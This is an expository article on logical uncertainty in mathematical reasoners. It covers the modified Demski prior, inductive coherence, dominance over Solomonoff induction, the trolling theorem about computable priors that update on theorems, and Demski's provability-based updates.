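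To approximate the modified prior at stage n, Garrabrant and colleagues take 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each, run the universal machine on each string for 2^n steps, and search for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n. The nth estimate for s is the exact probability, over all possible strings, that s ends up in the theory. This calculation is finite but far too large to be practical. At n = 3 it already involves eight strings of eight bits, or 64 bits in all, which have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible combinations.

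### Uniform and inductive coherence

Coherence in the limit does not constrain any particular estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a condition on the estimates, so that a reasoner would notice patterns among sentences before finding the proofs. Garrabrant first called this condition uniform coherence, and MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) records that it was renamed inductive coherence.

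The definition uses sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can list quickly, meaning that it prints φₙ within a time polynomial in n. Write Eₙ(s) for the nth estimate of the probability of s. The estimates are inductively coherent if they meet three conditions:

- Eₙ of a fixed contradiction, such as "0 = 1", goes to 0.
- If PA proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Eₙ(φₙ) converges.
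- If PA proves for every n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Eₙ(φₙ) + Eₙ(ψₙ) + Eₙ(χₙ) goes to 1.

The nth estimate applies to the nth sentence, so the procedure cannot wait for a proof of each sentence before estimating it. Suppose a fast program lists theorems φₙ whose shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. The third condition, with "0 = 1" in place of both ψₙ and χₙ, still implies that Eₙ(φₙ) goes to 1. Likewise, if a fast program lists pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the difference between their estimates goes to 0. The conditions also imply ordinary coherence in the limit, because a program that repeatedly prints the same sentence counts as a fast listing.

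An earlier definition, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2*, has no speed requirement. It applies the estimate at time t to the sentence a listing program has most recently finished, so a slower program gives the estimates more time for each sentence. The post left open whether any procedure meets this definition. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* shows that the modified Demski prior meets it, and credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein.

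The proof starts with a fast program w that lists only theorems. If w has 20 bits, each random string has about a one in a million chance of beginning with it. Stage 23 draws more than eight million strings, so the probability of missing w is below 0.04 per cent, and it goes to zero at later stages. After w is drawn, its output can clash only with sentences already in the list. Because w prints only theorems, any such sentences contradict PA on their own, and at late enough stages the search will have found that contradiction and rejected them. The probability that the process keeps the output of w therefore goes to 1, and so does Eₙ(φₙ).

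For the third condition, let w list the theorems "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true". The process must also settle each of the three sentences. A program that prints only φₙ needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n (about 13 bits for n = 100). Stage n draws 2^n strings, so with probability close to 1 it draws programs for each of the three sentences and for their negations.

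The approximation must then keep one sentence from each pair, and the consistency test guarantees this. The test rejects a set if it finds a contradiction in it, or if, for some sentence s, it can refute both the set with s added and the set with "not s" added. So s or "not s" can always be added to a set that has passed the test. Once all three sentences are settled and the theorem is in the list, the list contains exactly one of the three, so their probabilities add up to 1 in the limit.

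For the second condition, each φₙ implies the next, so in any completion the sentences are false up to some point and true from then on, or all false. For each possible switching point, some program lists the matching pattern of sentences and negations. Among the completions with that switching point, the approximation comes to match the program's output, so the conditional probability of φₙ goes to 1. Among the completions in which every sentence is false, this probability goes to 0. Averaged over all cases, Eₙ(φₙ) therefore converges to the probability that some sentence in the sequence is true.

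Inductive coherence guarantees that the estimates catch up with a fast pattern-finder after some number of stages, but each stage may take exponential time or longer. It also covers only logical relations between sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect it to lead a reasoner to assign probability 1/10 to claims that a remote digit of π is a 7. MIRI announced the result together with one on online learning with unbounded delays, and described finding a single method for both problems as the remaining task.

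### In what sense the priors are universal

Solomonoff's M is universal in that it dominates every computable distribution. One can compare a prior over sentences with M by letting sentences describe a sequence and looking at the probabilities the prior gives them. Demski conjectured in 2012 that his original prior, used in this way, is exponentially equivalent to the prior over programs that print location–bit pairs, with contradictory programs discarded. A distribution P exponentially dominates Q if P(x) > αQ(x)^β for some positive constants α and β. With β = 2, reaching a conclusion using P may take about twice as much evidence as using Q. The exponent is needed because the length of a sentence describing a program grows in proportion to the program's length, but the sentence may use several bits for each bit of the program.

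The modified prior avoids this loss by drawing programs directly. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* adds a new predicate S to the language of PA, where S(n) means that the nth bit of an observed sequence is 1. Some program simulates Solomonoff's universal machine on random input and prints the output as statements about S. PA places no constraints on S, so these statements never contradict it. If the simulation takes k extra bits, the modified prior gives every finite string at least 2^−k times the probability that M gives it.

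The dominance is also strict, meaning M does not dominate the modified prior. A program can print the statement "S(n) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ of arithmetic, where n is the number of φ. This list is consistent with PA and forces the observed sequence to be a completion of PA. The modified prior therefore gives the set of completions positive probability, while M gives it probability zero.

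A comment on that post points out that M is not quite a probability measure, because some programs stop printing, so its value on an infinite set of sequences depends on how one extends it. The following argument avoids this problem by using only finite strings. Suppose there were a constant c such that cM(x) was at least the modified prior's probability of x for every finite string x. Then, for every length n, the universal machine would have at least some fixed positive probability of printing n bits that begin a completion. Each of these events contains the next, so the machine would print an entire completion with positive probability, which is impossible. Therefore no such c exists, and for any number of bits, M's log-loss on some finite string exceeds the modified prior's by more than that number.

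The modified prior is still not universal among approximable priors, because the diagonal argument against the prior with a halting oracle shows that no approximable prior dominates all approximable priors. Its dominance over M also does not provide a usable universal predictor. As Sterkenburg argues about M, anyone who wants a prediction has to stop approximating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and so cannot be universal, and if no program decides, the predictor is not really usable.

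Dominance also doesn't guarantee convergence on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik showed that Solomonoff's predictions can fail to converge on some sequences that are random for a fair coin, and Saarinen (2025) extends their result in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*. The bound on total log-loss relative to each computable distribution still holds for these sequences.

### The two-update problem

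Suppose a reasoner with a Demski prior learns that a sentence is true. It can condition on the sentence, or add it to the axioms and rebuild the prior. These two updates generally give different probabilities, which is the two-update problem.

The toy case with A and B shows the difference. Without any axiom, the process gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4. The reasoner then learns that A implies B:

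| Combination | No axiom | Condition on "A implies B" | Add "A implies B" as an axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| A and not B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B and not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 |

Conditioning throws out the runs that end in "A and not B" and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Adding the axiom instead redirects those runs. The half that drew A first now end in "A and B", and the half that drew "not B" first now end in "neither A nor B", so the probability of "B and not A" doesn't change.

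The choice between the two updates can determine whether the modified prior learns at all. Suppose S(n) records the nth toss of a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, and the reasoner has seen 100 tosses. A program that prints random guesses with the right frequency matches a typical record of 100 tosses with probability about 2^−88. A program that prints only a guess about toss 101 needs roughly 13 bits to specify the number 101, plus a constant. If the observed tosses are axioms, any program that contradicts them is excluded, so most of the weight on the next toss comes from programs that made no earlier guesses and whose guesses about toss 101 need not reflect the 30 per cent frequency.

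Demski first presented this argument as a general problem with the modified prior. *Modified Demski Prior Problem* corrects that claim, saying that the argument works when the tosses are axioms but fails when the reasoner conditions on them. Under conditioning, a theory that begins with a guess about toss 101 must still match the first 100 tosses through programs drawn later, which multiplies its probability by about the same factor of 2^−88. Programs that track the frequency therefore keep their advantage. Both the original argument and the correction are informal.

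The correction helps with real coins but not with the digits of π. PA proves what those digits are, so they enter the prior as consequences of the axioms, whether or not the reasoner has computed them. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* conjectures that natural approximations of the modified prior fail to learn the frequencies in such sequences, but that they could succeed if PA's theorems were instead added by conditioning.

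The approximations handle proofs the same way they handle new axioms. When the search finds a contradiction, it removes the latest sentence and continues the run, which redirects the run's weight as in the last column of the table. Defining the prior for a finite set of axioms as the axiom-free prior conditioned on them would make the two answers agree, but it would not change how the estimates respond to newly found proofs.

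Paul Christiano's "paradox of ignorance" suggests why this might matter. Two reasoners use the same prior to judge a claim "for all n, φ(n)" that is true but unprovable in PA, but one has far more computing power. Both have a device that reports whether φ(n) holds, taking longer for larger n. The weaker reasoner learns from each small case, but the stronger one has already proved the small cases and given them probability 1, so the device's reports on them change nothing and it has to wait for large cases. Unless proving an instance raises the probability of the general claim as much as observing it would, extra computing power can leave a reasoner less confident in a true claim.

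A natural remedy is to start with a prior that contains no arithmetic and condition on each logical fact as someone proves it. M cannot be this prior because it does not allow conditioning on all of PA. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and Demski considered "backup machines", which can revise any bit of their output a bounded number of times. The staged approximation of a completion from the previous section can run on such a machine, so a prior over backup machines gives the completions positive probability. When they proposed this prior, it was an open question whether it remains approximable after conditioning on PA. A computable propositional prior can still be conditioned on finitely many theorems, but its probabilities at any moment then depend on which theorems came first.

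## Trollability: moving a belief at will by showing true theorems

When a reasoner with a computable propositional prior updates on theorems, its probabilities depend on which theorems it has seen. This is a problem because the probabilities need not settle down as more theorems come in. Someone who chooses the theorems can move the probability of a conjecture close to 0, then close to 1, then back again, as often as they like, without showing the reasoner anything false.

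### A prior of independent coin flips

The simplest propositional prior treats every unit as an independent fair coin. Truth tables then determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Let A be Goldbach's conjecture and B the sentence "there are two primes that add up to 100". Both begin with a quantifier, so they are units, and each of the four combinations of their truth values has probability 1/4.

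PA proves that A implies B, since 100 is an even number above 2. A reasoner who updates directly on "A implies B" drops the case in which A is true and B is false. The other three cases now have probability 1/3 each. A is true in one of them and B in two, so P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and P(B) rises to 2/3.

The same thing happens with 102, 104 and so on, because each even number supplies a fresh unit. Suppose the reasoner has learned k such implications. If A is false, the k sentences can have any truth values. If A is true, all k must be true, which has probability 1/2^k. The odds of A are therefore 1 to 2^k, and

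P(A) = 1/(1 + 2^k).

After ten implications, P(A) is 1/1,025, even though nobody has found any evidence against Goldbach's conjecture. The reasoner has only learned that the conjecture covers ten particular numbers.

Theorems of the form "C implies A" raise P(A) instead. For example, "every even number above 6 is the sum of two different primes" implies Goldbach's conjecture, because 4 = 2 + 2 and 6 = 3 + 3 cover the remaining cases. C can also be a sentence that PA refutes, such as "there is a prime between 24 and 28", because PA then proves that C implies every sentence, including A. Each such theorem rules out the case in which C is true and A is false. One theorem raises P(A) from 1/2 to 2/3, and k theorems, each with a fresh C, raise it to 2^k/(1 + 2^k).

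Every theorem of the first kind halves the odds of A, and every theorem of the second kind doubles them. The table follows a reasoner through three rounds:

| Theorems shown | Odds of A | P(A) | Initial probability that all theorems shown so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1:1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 of the form "A implies B" | 1:1,024 | 0.001 | about 1/2 |
| then 20 of the form "C implies A" | 1,024:1 | 0.999 | about 1/2,000 |
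| then 20 more of the form "A implies B" | 1:1,024 | 0.001 | about 1/2,100,000 |

The first ten theorems would not surprise the reasoner, which gave them a joint probability slightly above 1/2. It gave each later reversal a probability of only about 1/1,000, so each one adds about ten bits to the log-loss. So at the start, the reasoner is almost certain that its belief in A will not keep reversing.

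P(A) can keep falling because the rises that would balance the falls never happen. Before the reasoner learns whether "A implies B" is true, it gives the implication a 3/4 chance of being true, in which case P(A) falls to 1/3, and a 1/4 chance of being false, in which case A is true and P(A) rises to 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is the current value of P(A), as it should be for a Bayesian. But PA proves the implication, so P(A) can only fall.

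If the reasoner then proves B, P(A) returns to 1/2. The troll, the person choosing the theorems, therefore shows the implication but withholds B.

This prior is crude because it gives the millionth instance of Goldbach's conjecture the same probability as the first. A better prior would learn that such instances tend to be true, and each new implication would then lower P(A) by less. But the trolling theorem shows that for any computable prior, some choice of theorems keeps these changes from becoming too small to matter.

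### The trolling theorem

*An Untrollable Mathematician* uses the word "trollability" for a failure to converge in which someone can drive a Bayesian's beliefs "arbitrarily up or down, arbitrarily many times", by choosing the order of provable statements. Demski published the theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* and gives Scott Garrabrant most of the credit for the proof. It has four premises:

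- The prior is computable.
- It is propositionally coherent.
- It is weakly non-dogmatic, so no theorem has probability zero.
- The reasoner makes direct updates, which means that it conditions on each proved sentence being true.

Under these premises, if a sentence x has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can drive that probability as close to 0 or to 1 as they want by presenting a suitable sequence of theorems.

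The first step is to find a theorem t with P(t given x) ≤ 1/2. If there were none, every theorem would have probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. Since P is computable and P(x) is positive, these conditional probabilities are computable. Comparing them with 1/2 would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible because the two sets are recursively inseparable.

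The troll now shows the reasoner "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, so it has positive probability and the update is well defined. Two equivalences follow from truth tables:

- "x, and x implies t" is equivalent to "x and t".
- "not x, and x implies t" is equivalent to "not x", since an implication with a false first part is true.

After the update, the odds of x are therefore P(x and t)/P(not x), which gives

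new odds of x = old odds of x × P(t given x).

The multiplier is at most 1/2. For example, if P(x) is 0.8 and P(t given x) is 0.5, the odds of x fall from 4:1 to 2:1 and its probability falls to about 0.67. P(t given not x) makes no difference.

The updated prior still satisfies the premises. It is computable and propositionally coherent, and it gives every theorem positive probability because the conjunction of two theorems is a theorem. The troll can therefore find another theorem and repeat the step, and ten steps reduce even odds to 1:1,024 or lower.

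To raise the probability of x, the troll applies the same method to "not x". It finds a theorem u with P(u given not x) ≤ 1/2 and shows "not x implies u". This at least halves the odds of "not x" and so at least doubles the odds of x. Demski writes this update as "c implies x" for a refutable sentence c, which is equivalent when u is "not c". Twenty such steps raise odds of 1:1,024 to at least 1,024:1.

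A program may be able to compute the prior's values only to within some margin of error. If a sentence has probability exactly 1/2 given x, a program that compares this value with 1/2 may never halt, but a separating program must halt on every sentence. Allowing a small margin around 1/2 solves the problem, because a computable prior cannot keep all theorems a fixed distance above all refutable sentences. So for every ε > 0, some theorem has probability below 1/2 + ε given x. With ε = 0.01, each step multiplies the odds by less than 0.51, so eleven steps are enough instead of ten.

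The troll could also combine ten steps into one. It chooses a sentence t₁ whose probability given x is at most 1/2, then a t₂ whose probability given x and t₁ is at most 1/2, and so on up to t₁₀. The conjunction of all ten has probability at most 1/1,024 given x, so showing the single theorem "x implies t₁ and t₂ and … and t₁₀" lowers even odds on x to 1:1,024 or lower.

For a troll to drive the probability down and up forever, the prior must satisfy a condition slightly stronger than weak non-dogmatism. If x is undecidable, "x and t" is not a theorem, so its probability could be 0. Showing "x implies t" would then take P(x) to 0, and no later update could raise it. This cannot happen to an undecidable sentence if the prior gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. The coin-flip prior and other natural propositional priors meet this condition, so the troll can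 continue forever with them.

Demski compares the downward step with the effect of the Banach–Tarski paradox on belief in the axiom of choice. The axiom implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this conclusion incredible may reasonably lose some confidence in the axiom. The troll exploits the same reasoning, but with a consequence t that is a theorem of PA. The loss of confidence in x is unjustified because t holds whether or not x does, but the reasoner does not know this.

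### How strict the definition is

A reasoner is trollable only if a troll can move its probability back and forth again and again, bringing it as close to 0 and to 1 as the troll likes each time. A single large movement isn't enough, because it can be reasonable. For example, a long run of heads should make someone nearly certain that a coin is biased.

A prior whose probability for x could swing only between 0.001 and 0.999 would not be trollable as defined here. A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Abram Demski's hand-drawn presentation of 2018, argues that such bounded swings should count as trollability in a weaker sense. The reader is right about practical use, since anyone relying on the probability would be badly misled by such a swing.

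### What the troll needs

The troll never has to state a falsehood. It also never shows "not t", which together with "x implies t" would refute x. It relies entirely on the reasoner not having learned yet that t is true regardless of x.

The troll can be a program. Because the prior is computable, the program can calculate the same probabilities as the reasoner. To lower the probability of x, it does the following:

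1. List the theorems of PA one by one.
2. Compute the current probability of each listed theorem given x, with increasing accuracy.
3. When one of them is certain to be below 0.51, show the reasoner "x implies t" for that theorem t.
4. Update the prior in the same way as the reasoner, and return to step 1.

The search in step 3 always ends because such a theorem always exists, although no general bound limits how long it takes.

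A simpler program does not have to look for theorems with low probabilities. Suppose it lists the theorems as t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and shows "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂", "x implies t₃" in turn. After n steps, the odds of x are

P(x and t₁ and … and tₙ)/P(not x).

As n grows, the numerator approaches the probability that x and all theorems of PA are true. This is at most the total probability of the completions of PA, which is zero for every computable prior. P(x) therefore goes to 0. Demski's follow-up post of May 2016, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, uses this kind of argument for a reasoner that updates on the fact that a sentence is provable.

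Each step can be small. If each theorem multiplied the odds by 0.99, 690 theorems would take them from even to 1:1,024. A single program of this kind works against every computable prior that meets the premises. To produce swings, it only has to track the reasoner's probability for x and switch to "not x implies t₁", "not x implies t₂" and so on when that probability is low enough.

### The role of computability

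The troll cannot move a fully coherent prior, because such a prior already gives every theorem t probability 1, and updating on t changes nothing. In the odds formula, P(t given x) is 1 for every x with positive probability, so "x implies t" multiplies the odds by 1. The exact Demski prior is immune for this reason. Full coherence and Bayesian updating are therefore compatible with stable beliefs, and the conflict arises only when the prior must also be computable.

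Giving up another premise can also prevent trolling. The prior that describes a world with a single object assigns every sentence probability 0 or 1, so a troll has no intermediate probability to move, but this prior cannot be updated on some theorems. The trivial method that leaves every sentence at 0 until its proof appears changes each probability at most once, but is not propositionally coherent. The Eisenstat prior satisfies the first three premises and replaces the direct update.

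The theorem is consistent with the martingale convergence theorem, a standard result in probability theory. That result implies that as a Bayesian learns the answer to one question after another, the probability of any fixed statement settles at some value, with probability 1 by the Bayesian's own prior. The exceptions have total probability zero. Under a computable prior, the cases in which every theorem of PA is true also have total probability zero, so all of them can be exceptions. In *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2018), Abram Demski traces the convergence problems to this fact. A reasoner with such a prior is certain that its beliefs will settle, but they may not settle when it is shown true theorems.

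### Sentences that PA proves or refutes

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski argues that the troll can also move the probabilities of sentences that someone will later prove or refute, and can make the reasoner arbitrarily wrong about them until then. He is answering the objection that instability may not matter if it lasts only for undecidable sentences, since no proof will ever show beliefs about them to be wrong. The objection relies on the fact that the probability of any sentence PA proves or refutes eventually reaches 1 or 0 and stays there.

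The proof of the trolling theorem supports this answer, because it covers any x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose x is a theorem whose proof nobody has found, and the reasoner gives it probability 1/2. The troll can lower this to 1/1,025 by showing the reasoner ten implications. With more implications, the troll can bring the probability as close to 0 as it likes, but never to 0, because "x and t" is a theorem and so has positive probability. When the proof of x appears after ten implications, the reasoner's log-loss on x is about ten bits, compared with one bit if the probability had stayed at 1/2. If x is refutable, the troll can raise its probability to 1,024/1,025 in the same way.

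The objection removes little of the problem, because the time before a proof appears is also when a probability for x is useful. That time may last indefinitely if the shortest proof is too long for anyone to find. Nor can the reasoner set undecidable sentences aside, since no program can identify them.

### Misleading proof orders

Demski's main concern is that reasoners may troll themselves. A reasoner that searches for proofs decides which theorems it sees next, and it may choose a bad order. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* describes the troll as personifying a bad proof order in the reasoner's own theorem prover.

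Ordinary research habits could change a mathematician's belief in a conjecture this way without showing whether it is true. Suppose a mathematician with the coin-flip prior spends a week deriving consequences of Goldbach's conjecture. Unless they also prove those consequences, they end up doubting the conjecture, even if the consequences are all true. If they instead spend the week finding statements that imply the conjecture, they end up believing it, even if those statements are all false.

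The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published an essay criticizing Bayesianism in June 2017 and raised a similar problem in a later debate about it. The debate concerned the sentences "California will be a US state in 2100" and "the US will exist in 2100". A commenter proposed giving each an independent probability of 98 per cent, then updating on the fact that the first implies the second. This gives 97.96 per cent for the first and 99.96 per cent for the second, which seems harmless.

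In reply, nostalgebraist wrote a program to apply the same update to longer chains, in which each sentence implies the next and all of them start at 0.7. The last sentence reaches 0.95 in a chain of three, 0.99 in a chain of five and 0.99988 in a chain of ten. The last of ten sentences can be false only if all the others are false, and ten independent sentences are all false with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Some increase is reasonable, because the last sentence is the weakest claim in the chain. But most of the increase comes from treating ten closely related sentences as independent, and it occurs without anyone selecting the implications to mislead.

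The commenter objected that selected evidence can mislead any method, not just Bayesian updating. Someone who tosses a coin ten times and reveals only the heads can make an unsuspecting observer believe the coin is biased. But nostalgebraist thinks the problem can arise without an adversary, because even a fair order can contain an unlucky run of theorems that all push the belief in the same direction.

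The coin-flip prior is an example of this. Suppose each new theorem is equally likely to halve or double the odds of A. After 100 theorems, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the odds are at least 1,024:1 for or against A. With probability 1, the odds eventually pass every level in both directions infinitely often. A random order therefore trolls this reasoner without anyone intending it. The trolling theorem guarantees only that some bad order exists, so it does not establish whether random orders do this to every computable prior.

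A comment on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggests proving theorems in a more balanced order. Whenever the theorem prover finds "x implies y" for a theorem y, it would immediately find "not x implies y" too, which would keep the probability of x within a certain range. This works with the coin-flip prior and a fresh y. The first theorem lowers P(x) from 1/2 to 1/3, and the second raises it back to 1/2.

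This rule does not work in general. By truth tables, the two theorems together are equivalent to y, so the pair multiplies the odds of x by P(y given x)/P(y given not x), which need not be close to 1. For example, the troll can choose y to be the sentence "x implies t". Then "x implies y" is equivalent to "x implies t" and at least halves the odds, while "not x implies y" is a tautology and changes nothing, so the troll can follow the rule at every step and still drive the probability of x towards 0.

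*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* left open whether any order of proofs leads to convergence in its setting, but such an order does exist for direct updates. Let Cₙ be the conjunction of the first n theorems in some list. Conditioning on C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on gives a sequence of probabilities for each sentence. These probabilities may fluctuate, but any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a convergent subsequence, and a standard diagonal argument finds one subsequence of the conjunctions that works for all sentences at once. A reasoner shown only those conjunctions would eventually learn every theorem, and all its probabilities would converge.

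The limit gives every theorem probability 1, so it is a fully coherent prior and is not computable. So no program could both produce such an order and guarantee how close the probabilities are to their final values.

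## Two attempts to avoid the result: updating on provability and predicting the source

A reasoner could avoid the trolling theorem by using a rule other than Bayes' to update its probabilities on proofs. In early 2016 Demski was reluctant to give up Bayes' rule, because of an argument that learning a proof ought to be a Bayesian update. He first kept the rule but had the reasoner condition on "PA proves s" instead of "s is true". Later he asked whether predicting which theorems the troll will show could protect a prior from trolling.

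### Why learning a proof might have to be a Bayesian update

The argument starts from counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Slepnev adapted to mathematics in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). In a later version, a reliable predictor called Omega commits to a rule before computing the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, Omega asks a person for $100. If the digit is 1, Omega gives that person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0. Omega then computes the digit, announces that it is 0 and asks for the money.

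Someone who already knows the digit has no reason to pay, since paying loses $100 and gains nothing. But someone who decides in advance, with even odds on the digit, expects to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 by choosing to pay. Slepnev restates this as a problem for a program that must write its own successor. The program can't compute the digit, but its successor can. Deciding whether the successor pays amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 on one value of the digit and loses $100 on the other. The program takes the bet, so it writes a successor that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is 0, although a successor that acted on that proof would refuse. A reasoner that revises its beliefs in the ordinary way would therefore stop its later self from acting on the revised beliefs, which makes it reflectively inconsistent.

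One reader objected that the problem is ill defined. If the digit is 1, nobody can verify that it is 0, so it is unclear what "would have paid after verifying it" means. Another comment suggests that Omega could compare proof lengths and treat the person as a payer if "the digit is 0 implies that they pay" has a shorter proof than "the digit is 0 implies that they refuse". This gives the question an answer, but the answer depends on how hard the digit is to compute relative to how hard the person is to predict.

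Slepnev tentatively concluded that a reasoner should judge its policies by a prior over mathematical sentences that it never revises. Decision theorists call such a reasoner updateless, but it can still calculate. If someone offers an ordinary bet on the digit, the policy "compute the digit, then bet on the result" does well by the original prior. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt with Paul Christiano to find a suitable prior over theories that may be inconsistent. They first tried building theories one sentence at a time, rejecting only additions that led to a short proof of a contradiction. This failed because the process can get stuck at a sentence A for which adding either A or "not A" leads to such a proof.

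Demski used the same argument to derive a requirement on updates. If no predictor rewards a reasoner for what it would have done in impossible situations, the policy that looks best in advance should also look best later. In advance, the reasoner judges what to do after a proof of s using its probabilities conditional on getting that proof. If its later probabilities differ from these, it may do things it previously considered mistakes.

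In the toy case behind the two-update problem, after a proof of "A implies B", conditioning gives A probability 1/3, while adding the implication as an axiom gives it 3/8. Suppose someone then offers a ticket for 35 cents that pays a dollar if A is true. A reasoner that adds axioms buys the ticket and expects to gain 2.5 cents. By its earlier conditional probabilities, the purchase loses about 1.7 cents on average, so it would have preferred to rule the purchase out.

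Christiano's paradox of ignorance, from a 2014 report that MIRI published, is another reason to treat proofs as evidence. Suppose the paradox's weaker and stronger reasoners both give "for all n, φ(n)" probability 0.2 and think that if it is false, each of the first few instances has an independent 1/2 chance of being true. When the weaker reasoner observes φ(1) and φ(2), the odds of the general claim go from 0.2:0.8 to 0.2:0.2, so its probability rises to 0.5. The stronger reasoner has already proved both instances and set their probabilities to 1, but has left the general claim at 0.2, so it must also observe φ(3) and φ(4) to reach 0.5. If it had treated its proofs as evidence, it would have reached 0.5 without observing anything.

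*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that there is no paradox here, because the stronger reasoner may know other reasons why φ(1) and φ(2) are true, which would leave less for the general claim to explain. One reply is that the stronger reasoner can keep the claim's probability at 0.2 only if it does not treat the two instances as evidence for the claim. Another is that in Christiano's example the other reasons are just direct calculations of φ for small numbers. The replies seem right about this example. Calculating φ separately for each number does not explain why it is true for all of them, and nobody selected those numbers for their results.

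### Conditioning on provability

Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) proposes a prior for which every proof is Bayesian evidence. The reasoner conditions on the sentence "PA proves s", written □s, which is a sentence of arithmetic because numbers can code proofs. The symbol ◊s means "PA does not refute s".

Learning □s should make the reasoner certain of s. Propositional coherence does not ensure this, since truth tables treat □s and s as unrelated units. Demski therefore uses a stronger logic called GLS, which covers the general truths about provability in PA. For example, if PA proves both s and "s implies t", then it proves t. GLS also contains "□s implies s" for every s, which means that whatever PA proves is true. If PA is consistent, it can't prove this principle for every s, because the case where s is "0 = 1" is equivalent to PA's consistency, which PA can't prove.

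Despite this extra strength, GLS is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a finite set of sentences is consistent with it. Like truth tables, it ignores the internal structure of quantified sentences, apart from statements about provability. The related logic GL contains only the laws of provability that PA can prove. GL would not serve Demski's purpose because it allows □s to be true while s is false, so learning □s could leave the reasoner unsure of s.

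Demski builds the prior the same way as his 2012 prior, except that the process checks each random sentence only for consistency under GLS. It can't get stuck as Slepnev and Christiano's process did, because for any sentence s, at least one of s and "not s" can be added to a GLS-consistent set without making it inconsistent. The prior is computable because each check finishes and the probability that s is still unsettled shrinks at a known rate as the process draws more sentences.

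As an example of the update, consider the ten sentences "the 1,000th digit of π is d", with d running from 0 to 9. A prior that treats them as unrelated may give each probability 0.5, for a total of 5. If the reasoner then conditions on the provability of "exactly one of these ten sentences is true", the ten probabilities add up to 1, and each is 0.1 if the prior treats all ten alike.

Demski calls the update naturalistic because it doesn't depend on what found the proof. If an observation makes □s 99 per cent probable, s must be at least 99 per cent probable too, since □s implies s. The reasoner can therefore learn from an outside theorem prover as it does from its own, which is how the proposal avoids the paradox of ignorance. In the comments, a reader asked why the reasoner should not just condition on s. The reply was that the earlier self does not automatically trust whatever its later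 self claims to have proved, and would remove a rule that made it do so.

Demski proposed this prior without showing that its probabilities converge as the reasoner learns more theorems. The provability version of the trolling theorem shows that they do not converge if the reasoner learns the theorems in certain orders.

### The provability version of the trolling theorem

Let P be a computable, weakly non-dogmatic prior that is coherent relative to GLS, and let x be a conjecture such as Goldbach's. As before, the troll proves sentences of the form "x implies y", where y is a theorem of PA. The reasoner now conditions on □(x implies y), and the argument concerns the probability of ◊x ("PA does not refute x") rather than the probability of x.

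If PA refutes x, it proves that x implies every sentence, including y. The update therefore removes no cases in which ◊x is false, and

new odds of ◊x = old odds of ◊x × P(□(x implies y) given ◊x).

The troll needs a theorem y for which the multiplier is at most 1/2. Suppose the multiplier were above 1/2 for every theorem. PA can't prove both "x implies y" and "x implies not y" unless it refutes x, so given ◊x, the probabilities of □(x implies y) and □(x implies not y) add up to at most 1. If y is refutable, "not y" is a theorem, so the probability of □(x implies not y) is above 1/2 and that of □(x implies y) is below 1/2. Comparing the multiplier with 1/2 would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. As with direct updates, the troll may have to accept a multiplier of 0.51.

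The lemma in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* differs slightly, stating that for some theorem y, P(◊y given ◊x) is at most 1/2. Its proof is mistaken because it treats "PA does not prove c" as no more probable than "PA refutes c", whereas in GLS it is at least as probable. The lemma is also false in general, since a reasoner may be almost certain that PA settles hardly any sentences and so give ◊y a high probability for every theorem y. The theorem still holds because halving the odds requires only the weaker claim about □(x implies y).

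Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of 0.9 to PA not refuting Goldbach's conjecture. If it then sees ten theorems that each halve its odds, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:1,024. The reasoner is now more than 99 per cent sure that PA refutes the conjecture, although it has seen only theorems that the conjecture implies.

Two corollaries extend the result from ◊x to x. In GLS, a true sentence is never refutable, so P(x) is at most P(◊x), and driving P(◊x) towards 0 also drives P(x) towards 0. To raise P(x), the troll applies the method to "not x", which drives the probability that PA does not refute "not x" towards 0. Refuting "not x" is the same as proving x, so P(□x) rises towards 1, and so does P(x), because □x implies x.

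To move a probability up and down forever, the troll needs a sentence x for which □x and □(not x) both keep a positive probability however many theorems the reasoner learns. Demski uses another separation argument to show that such sentences exist. Suppose that for every sentence x, one of these two probabilities eventually became zero. A program could then feed the theorems of PA to the prior one by one until one did, and answer "refutable" if it was the probability of □x and "theorem" if it was that of □(not x). When x is a theorem, so is □x, and its probability can never become zero. Likewise, the probability of □(not x) can never become zero when x is refutable. The program would always halt and never confuse a theorem with a refutable sentence, which is impossible.

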